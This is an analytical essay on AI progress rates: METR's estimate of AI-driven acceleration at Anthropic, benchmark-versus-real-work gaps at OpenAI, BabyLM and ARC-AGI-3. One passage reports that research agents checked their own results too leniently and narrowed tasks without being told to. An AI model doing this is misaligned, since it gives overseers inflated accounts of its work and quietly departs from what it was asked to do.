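 Three measures with different tasks all bent within the same few months, just as developers changed how they trained models.

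### A boost that could run out

Reinforcement learning may have given models a temporary boost, because developers started with a small budget for it and could increase that budget quickly. Suppose a company spends 100 units of computation on training a model, of which 1 goes to reinforcement learning. These are the costs of increasing that part tenfold, three times in a row:

| Reinforcement learning | Everything else | Total | Increase in total |
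|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100 | |
| 10 | 99 | 109 | 9% |
| 100 | 99 | 199 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 1,099 | 452% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds little to the cost of a model, but the third adds about four and a half times the cost of the whole previous model. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total budget. If most of the recent speed-up came from the cheap increases, progress should slow when they end.

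There is no clear sign of a slowdown yet. The ECI has kept rising at least as fast as the 2024–2026 line predicts, and time horizons are still doubling in about four months or less. But developers may still have room to increase reinforcement learning, or another source of improvement may have replaced it as its effect faded.

Even a temporary period of faster growth would have a lasting effect. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. If growth then returned to the old rate, horizons would remain about six times as long as they would have been otherwise.

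### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The evidence for a second speed-up comes mainly from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later. In spring 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that Anthropic might be starting one, but it was too early to tell.

Anthropic said at the time that AI hadn't caused the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes the company's statement that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but didn't publish the details of their advance.

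In August, METR began an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, and on 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

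METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes models the company hasn't released. METR compared the growth in scores before and after October 2025. Its result depends on how it does the analysis:

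| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | about 2 times (1.3–3) |

Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

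The public ECI gives a similar result for Anthropic. In Epoch AI's September data, the company's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 by June 2026, or about 22 points a year, 1.7 times the earlier rate. This is a rough check, because a release a few weeks earlier or later would change both rates.

### How much of it is due to AI?

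METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change, but thinks causes other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. METR's estimate doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview, because human research could have started the speed-up and AI could have kept it going.

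Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed the reasons for it from the published version. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could say where its findings depended on redacted material, and it lists what it couldn't discuss. It also says much of this material has several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it remain uncertain.

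In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

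The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of METR's investigation and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the investigators agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

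Cotra also explains why doubling the rate of progress would take far more than doubling researchers' speed. Progress comes from more computation and better algorithms. Suppose each contributes 0.5 units a year, for a total of 1. Doubling the total to 2 without faster growth in computation would require 1.5 units from algorithms, three times as much as before.

Researchers also need computation for experiments, and AI doesn't automatically give them more of it. In the simple formula Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally:

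rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computation for experiments)

If computation stays the same, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra uses a two- to threefold rise, which takes four to nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

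The match is weak support for the 80%, because the formula is very simple and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. If the staff's figure is much too high, either AI contributes less than METR thinks or research needs less labour than the formula assumes.

### What forecasters concluded

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very rapidly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. (If causes multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) That would put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

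Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a chance of under 4% that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would prefer its AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

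They reached this forecast in several ways. Some of their calculations extended recent trends, without assuming that progress would keep accelerating, and gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their existing model of AI progress and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a middle result of February 2027.

The February date deserves less weight than the simpler forecasts. It comes from futures that were very unlikely under the model, and the authors think the model has an error they couldn't find. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the forecast moved to a later date.

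### The same boost, a year later?

The main alternative explanation is that Anthropic benefited from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. After METR's findings came out, nostalgebraist made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short comments that the blogger still adds to. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and its models held most of the records at the time. Anthropic's rate didn't rise that year, but roughly doubled in late 2025.

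If so, each company sped up once, and the industry's best models aren't now improving four times as fast as they did before 2024. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because the assistants weren't good enough then. nostalgebraist asks why we should need them to explain such a similar change at Anthropic.

The ECI records support part of this. Ten of the 13 reasoning models that set a record up to June 2026 came from OpenAI, and only one, Claude Fable 5, came from Anthropic. A single straight line also fits all 13 reasonably well, which would be surprising if the whole industry had sped up twice.

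But OpenAI may have sped up again too. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's best score rose by about 13 points a year between September 2024 and October 2025, and then by about 21 a year until April 2026. If the late boost were specific to Anthropic, OpenAI's rate shouldn't have changed. This evidence is weak, because all three scores lie within the expected range around the straight line.

Another possibility is that Mythos was a one-off jump, perhaps because it was a larger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue this from the public models alone, but says the internal models rule it out. Including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

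The internal models may add less evidence than their number suggests. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and points out that two of the internal models share dates with public models, so they are probably versions of the same models. A jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well. METR argues against a jump alone, but this version also includes a smaller, lasting speed-up.

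These explanations imply different rates of improvement for 2027. If Anthropic got a delayed boost from reinforcement learning, its rate should stay about the same, or fall once further increases in reinforcement learning become too expensive. If AI now drives most of the speed-up, better models should raise the rate again, unless new ideas become harder to find as quickly as the models improve.

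## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

The tests behind these growth rates are much tidier than most jobs. METR points out that most jobs don't consist of well-specified tasks that a program can score, and that they often involve dealing with other people. The AI agents it tested (models that can run programs and carry out a task in many steps) did worse on messier tasks. They also scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

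A model can do much worse on real work than on tests and still improve equally fast at both. The gap is evidence of slower progress on real work only if it keeps growing. Suppose a model's time horizon is 32 times shorter on real work than on tests. If both horizons double every four months, real work stays 20 months behind, because 32 is five doublings. But if the real-work horizon doubles only once a year, the gap grows from 32 times to 512 times in two years.

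In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Benjamin Todd (2026) argues that people often confuse how good AI is at a task with how fast it is improving. He thinks AI is just a couple of years behind on tasks whose results are hard to check. A few abilities, such as research taste and creative writing, may be improving more slowly than average, but probably still fast. METR's first time-horizon study gives him some support, because models succeeded less often on its messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. However, even those tasks were scored automatically, so they were still very different from ordinary work.

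### OpenAI's agents at work

OpenAI has published two sets of measurements of how well agents do the tasks its researchers give them. In the first, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an AI system judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, and success rates generally rose in several groups between January and July.

Two features of the method may raise those rates. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and an agent's work is probably easiest to judge on the kind of task that agents do well. It also counted tasks as successes when a human had intervened, which happened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

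The second set came out on 18 November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It gives success rates for agents working without human help, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November figures don't contradict this, because they cover agents working without human direction. Those agents still failed about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day.

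Researchers' use of agents has grown quickly. The median researcher used over $600 worth a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. Some use up to $23,000 worth a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. These figures show that researchers find agents worth using, but they don't measure how good the results are.

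OpenAI counts lines of code and experiments too, and keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and OpenAI notes that its researchers also have much more computing power for experiments than they did in 2025. Because the index is based on benchmarks, it can't show whether benchmark gains carry over to research.

Some of the best evidence of a practical effect comes from how often OpenAI's researchers ask colleagues for help. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead.

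### What researchers choose to delegate

Agents' success rates vary widely by task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking for problems while a model was training, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The overall success rate can therefore rise without the agents improving at any task. If researchers delegate only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate rises from about 30% to 47%.

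Something like this may have happened. In OpenAI's September data, the two uses of agents that grew most notably between January and August were technical help, which its staff say agents are very good at, and monitoring. Researchers may also have learned which jobs aren't worth giving to an agent.

But changes in what researchers delegate can also hide progress. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length corrects for part of this, but a three-hour task in October may still have been harder than a three-hour task in March. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks by giving the March and October agents the same sample of old requests. Without such a test, the doubling from 23% to 46% is good evidence that agents became more useful to researchers, but weaker evidence of how much the agents themselves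 improved.

### Twelve minutes or seven hours?

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He uses figures from OpenAI and from the model card (the technical description) of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and compares 80% time horizons.

Naam converts models' ECI scores into METR time horizons to get the benchmark figures. For comparable models, these are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. For the most capable models, he gets 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

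The 12 minutes can be roughly checked against OpenAI's published success rates. By METR's formula, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^α, where h is the 50% horizon. Take 2.8 hours as the typical length in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one (the geometric means of their limits). For October, the steps are:

- A 46% success rate means odds of 0.85, and 35% means odds of 0.54.
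- Doubling the task's length therefore divides the odds by 1.58, so 2^α = 1.58 and α is about 0.66.
- The odds reach 1 at 2.2 hours, which is the 50% horizon.
- They reach 4 at 0.27 hours, or about 16 minutes, which is the 80% horizon.

Sixteen minutes is close enough to 12 to suggest that Naam's figure for OpenAI is about right. The check is rough, because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour.

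Naam's conversion from ECI scores also holds up fairly well. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 at its launch, 16 points above GPT-5. If the 50% horizon doubles about every five points, Astra's is 9.2 times GPT-5's 214 minutes, or about 33 hours. In METR's first study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put Astra's 80% horizon between 5.5 and 8 hours. Naam's ratio of 33 implies 6.6 hours, which is within that range.

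But the conversion is sensitive to the number of points per doubling. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, each doubling corresponded to about four points instead of five. Using four would give Astra an 80% horizon of roughly 9.5 to 14 hours and make the gap with OpenAI's internal tasks as large as 70-fold. The gap is very large either way, but the exact ratio isn't reliable.

### Is real work improving more slowly?

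Naam also says that the gap is growing, and this is the more important claim. According to him, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew dramatically more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. Repeating the calculation above for March gives these results:

| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
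| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |

The top row supports Naam, but the bottom row doesn't, because its doubling time of five months is only slightly longer than the roughly four months on METR's recent tests. The rows differ because agents improved most on the longest tasks. Their odds of success rose 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours and 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours. The formula predicts almost no improvement on very short tasks because it extends that pattern to them.

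Agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Even without the formula, this shows that the length of task they could handle at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. Some of this growth, like any growth in the 80% horizon, may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

These data suggest that models' reliability is improving more slowly than their ability to succeed sometimes. That matters much more to a company that wants to stop checking an agent's work than to a researcher who can tell at a glance whether an experiment ran. But I don't think the data establish that models are improving much more slowly at real work than on tests.

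Benchmark forecasts also depend heavily on the success rate required. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's published results and projects that agents will reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take people a working week by about December 2026. It projects an 80% success rate on tasks that take a working month only between September 2028 and August 2030. The paper cautions that even these dates don't show when agents could reliably build and maintain complete software products.

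### Other explanations for the gap

One of the three objections that Naam's addendum addresses is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. It covers many subjects, so a model can gain points in mathematics without getting better at the programming that OpenAI's researchers delegate. But Astra's reported time horizon on METR-style tasks, about 40 hours at 50% success, doesn't depend on the ECI, and it is still 18 times as long as the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's internal tasks.

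Anthropic's public models are not far enough ahead of OpenAI's and Google's to explain a gap of 33 times, which is about five doublings, or 18 to 20 months of progress at recent rates. When Astra came out, Claude Fable 5.1 was two ECI points behind it.

Anthropic's unreleased models could be better, but outsiders have little evidence. Naam criticises the company for publishing less than OpenAI and for redacting the most compelling evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research. Anthropic does report that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task, working from a broad request under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind these figures, which aren't comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

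The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but real requests can depend on a missing file or an idea that turns out not to work. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With α at 1, this divides the 80% horizon by four but the 50% horizon by only 1.4, so the 50% horizon is a safer basis for comparing real work with tests.

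The choice of whom to time could matter even more. METR times people who are new to a task, while a researcher at OpenAI usually knows the project. METR found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers, so if OpenAI's time estimates assume somebody who knows the code, a two-hour task at OpenAI would be a 10- to 36-hour task on METR's scale. That could account for much of Naam's gap, but it wouldn't make the agents any more useful to OpenAI, because its researchers would still need only two hours for the task.

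### Work that needs judgment

OpenAI's interviews with its researchers suggest that agents are weakest at deciding what is worth doing. The researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over agents in ideas.

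METR tried to test this kind of ability in its November 2026 update. Newsroom America describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results are poor, but the models had improved. On the design task, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". We can't calculate a growth rate from two verbal grades. A model could also improve from terrible to nearly acceptable without producing a design METR would use, so a count of useful designs would stay at zero.

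Kinniment and colleagues conclude in the update's title that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Matt Putz, a co-author, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. This is partly because an experienced researcher may need an hour to decide whether one proposed experiment is any good, and a colleague may disagree.

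Studies of complete research projects have found similar weaknesses. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asked agents to write follow-ups to 15 papers from American national laboratories, using directions the original scientists had proposed. The submissions were unreliable and incomplete. Agents checked their own results too leniently, didn't backtrack often enough when an approach failed, and narrowed the task without being told to. Longer runs didn't necessarily produce better papers.

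In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days to do research based on existing papers. The researchers chose just one question from an original paper, and the agent still made no progress towards answering it. The team had got a very different result in an earlier experiment on building an iPhone app, and had also found that models reproduce published research far better than they could two years before.

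The underlying models may not be the only cause of the failure. Two-thirds of the people who responded to the team said that limitations of the scaffold around the model might explain a failed run. Anthropic had also deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Both studies measured agents at one point in time, so they can show that performance is low but not whether it is improving slowly.

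### From code to finished products

In a 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR tested whether AI makes programmers faster. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

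This trial is one of the best pieces of evidence that good test scores don't guarantee faster work. It used the models of early 2025, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour or less on METR's tests. The participants also knew their own code extremely well and had little to gain from help. The result might have been very different for programmers starting on an unfamiliar project.

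In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, programmers returning from the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI's help with, so the remaining tasks were probably ones where AI helped less. METR decided to redesign the experiment. The figures are too uncertain to give a rate of improvement, but the estimate for the returning programmers went from a slowdown to a speed-up in about a year.

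Faster coding doesn't automatically produce more software that people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match, MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Before a release, somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what doesn't work, and AI may speed up those jobs much less.

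Such bottlenecks can greatly limit the gains from faster coding. Suppose coding takes up 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The total time falls to 77% of what it was, so a team can make 30% more releases. If coding then became instantaneous, the team could make only about 56% more releases than without AI. Its output would level off even if the models' coding horizon kept doubling every four months.

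## Do models learn faster than people?

Human babies learn language much faster and more efficiently than large language models, according to *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Those who say AI improves exponentially while people learn slowly seem to believe the opposite. Both can be right, because a new model generation takes much less time than a childhood but uses far more text.

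### Progress per year

OpenAI took about 34 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 29 months to get from there to GPT-5, and 13 months to reach GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed two months later. (Companies choose their own version numbers, so the shrinking gaps don't prove that progress sped up.)

A child born when GPT-3 came out, in May 2020, is now six and a half. She can talk and run, and she's probably learning to read, at the age when reading scores rise fastest. In the same period, language models went from making mistakes in school arithmetic to solving research problems in theoretical physics. Physics students usually need more than 20 years to get that far. This comparison doesn't need a scale with equal units, because it depends only on who reached a certain level sooner.

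In mathematics, physics and programming, models have progressed faster per year than any person. But a three-year-old can remember what happened the day before, which models still can't do unaided.

### Progress per word

Stanford psychologist Michael Frank compares the amount of language that children and models learn from in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). He estimates that a child in a talkative home hears up to a million words a month, while a child who hears little speech gets about 100,000. Someone who also reads two or three books a week might have heard or read 400 million words by age 20.

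Aschenbrenner noted that Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 11 trillion English words, at about three-quarters of a word per token.

| Learner | Words heard or read | Llama 3 had this many times more |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 1.9 million |
| Five-year-old in a talkative home | 60 million | 190,000 |
| Typical thirteen-year-old (round figure) | 100 million | 110,000 |
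| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 28,000 |

The figure for thirteen-year-olds is a common rule of thumb. At Frank's two monthly rates, a child would hear 16 million or 156 million words of speech by that age. Many developers keep the size of their training data secret, but frontier models now train on tens of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would get about 225,000 times as many words as the rule of thumb assumes for a thirteen-year-old. At a million words a month, a person would need more than 900,000 years to hear everything in Llama 3's training data.

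In a 2025 talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank put the gap at a factor of at least 1,000 to 10,000, and sometimes as much as a million.

These ratios compare learners who end up knowing different things. Llama 3 can write computer code and answer questions about contract law, which few thirteen-year-olds can do. Frank also warns that researchers often test models on complex reasoning but give children simple tasks with a lot of help. He still expects a gap under fairer tests, because adults, none of whom have read a trillion words, can pass most of the tests that researchers give models.

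### What the word counts leave out

Frank gives three possible reasons why children need so little language. The first is evolution, which may have given babies some understanding of objects and people, or a brain that picks it up quickly. But the human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold less than a gigabyte of information. It could contain a very good way of learning, but not a large store of knowledge.

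The second reason is that children use all their senses. A toddler who hears "spoon" may be looking at the spoon, holding it or chewing it, while a language model gets mostly text. If we counted everything a child sees and touches, the gap in data would shrink and might reverse. Sight can't be the whole explanation, though, because children born blind also learn to talk.

The third reason is that people talk *with* children. Adults use simpler sentences, respond to what the child says and answer when she asks what something is. Frank thinks a kind of interaction probably also explains why ChatGPT responds so well in conversation, since its developers trained it with feedback from people.

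### Models on a child's diet

Researchers can investigate the gap by giving a model only as many words as a child gets. They have done this since 2023 in a yearly competition called BabyLM, where teams train models on no more than 100 million words, or ten million in a smaller category. The organisers provide a collection that includes conversations with young children, children's books, film subtitles and Wikipedia articles in simple English, but teams can use other texts.

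The models do best at grammar. The main test uses pairs of sentences such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks", and a model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the models did about as well on this test as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which was trained on far more data. A model can learn a lot of grammar from 100 million words. On GLUE, a set of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the BabyLM models did worse than both Llama and people.

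They also can't reliably learn a new task from instructions or examples in a prompt. Tests of this kind were planned, but the organisers found the training data too limited. The organisers cite research in which the mechanism behind this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Frank points out that a child who has heard far fewer words can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

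Even the good grammar results may make the models look better than they are. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, object that teams usually train on the same text several times. The rules now allow ten passes through 100 million words, or a billion words in total. Children may hear a favorite story ten times, but they don't hear everything that often. Many models also train on text unlike what a child hears. Speech addressed to children made up only about 10% of the training data for the winner of the second competition.

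Bazin and colleagues find that training on more realistic data has mixed effects, and that the resulting models generally remain below human level on grammar tests. Putting the easiest sentences first doesn't consistently help either. The winning teams have mostly changed the model's design or how they train it.

BabyLM has also tried adding pictures and interaction, but the organisers dropped these as separate categories in 2026. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that there were too few entries, no interactive model beat the best text-only ones, and no picture model beat the organisers' own examples. This is only weak evidence against Frank's second and third explanations, because a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for holding a spoon, and the "teacher" in the winning interactive entry of 2025 was another language model that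 scored stories for coherence, readability and creativity.

The gap was still there in 2026. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that by early May the best English grammar score in the new multilingual category was 80.75%, where guessing would give 50%. The gap may not apply to learning words. Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reports in the Russian science magazine N + 1 that the vocabulary of a network that learned from audio recordings of a thousand days of infants' surroundings grew at a similar pace to children's.

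### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning by counting how many moves a newcomer needs to work out a game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 games played on a grid of coloured squares. The player starts without knowing the rules or the goal, and has to work out how to win by pressing keys or clicking on squares and seeing what happens. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

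The score for each level is:

score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model takes, and h is the human standard. If the human standard is 10 actions, a model that needs 10 gets 100%, one that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A model can get slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the human standard, but not on a whole game. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels get zero.

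To set the standard, the foundation invited 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. A typical attempt took about seven minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The often-quoted claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that an average person solves them all. The standard for each level is the median result among people who completed it, so a model that scores 100% has matched the successful players.

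In March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people need. A model that used nearly all of those actions to finish every level would score about 4%, so the March models must have failed to finish most levels.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had raised the best score to 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

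| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | |

Faisal (2026) reports the 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two standard scores for November come from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

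In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to this extra software.

The suspicion is reasonable, because custom software can account for much of a model's score. With software designed around a few of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. Astra's adapted setup, however, manages the model's memory and, according to ARC Prize, doesn't supply strategies. People also remember the reasons for their recent moves, so the adapted setup is closer to the conditions for the human players, while the standard one is better for comparing models from different companies.

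The jump from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months exaggerates the improvement because the formula squares the ratio of human actions to model actions. If people need ten actions, a model that cuts its actions from 40 to 20 raises its score from 6% to 25%. Researchers also disagree about whether the early models were bad at learning or just at seeing. People see a coloured picture, but a model may get a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend on perception, not planning. The foundation had concluded the opposite, because Opus 4.6 could solve some games from the same input once it had the right strategy.

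The test counts only actions, so extra thinking doesn't lower the score. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. The human testers cost about $13 to $21 per game, including a $5 bonus for each game they solved.

The test also doesn't account for what the player learned beforehand. The people had years of experience with objects and video games, but Astra had trained on far more text and possibly on many similar puzzles. In the foundation's tests on an older ARC test, Gemini 3 matched numbers to the correct colours although nobody had told it the code. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less useful. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is.

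Even so, the best models can now learn these games in about as few moves as people. It is no longer fair to say that models know a lot but are terrible at learning anything new, though that was a reasonable description a year ago.

### Why practice gets less rewarding

When people practise a skill, they usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Psychologists often describe this with a power law:

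T = T₁ · N^(−b)

T₁ is the time someone takes on the first attempt, T is the time on attempt number N, and b determines how quickly they improve. Each doubling of practice reduces the time by the same percentage. Suppose somebody needs ten minutes to fold her first paper crane, and each doubling saves 20% (so b is about 0.32):

| Attempt | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 8 minutes |
| 4 | 6.4 minutes |
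| 32 | 3.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 1.1 minutes |

Her second crane takes two minutes less than her first, but her 1,024th takes only 16 seconds less than her 512th.

Real learning is bumpier than this. A typist who switches from two fingers to ten may be slower for weeks before she passes her old speed. Small language models can also learn unevenly. In the 2025 BabyLM competition, they did not start improving at forming the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed" until they had trained on 10 to 50 million words.

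Still, models also get diminishing returns from training. Each extra trillion tokens improves a model's predictions by less than the trillion before. Developers have kept making better models partly by training them on far more tokens. Frank estimates that GPT-3 was trained on half a trillion tokens, so Llama 3 was trained on about 30 times as many four years later.

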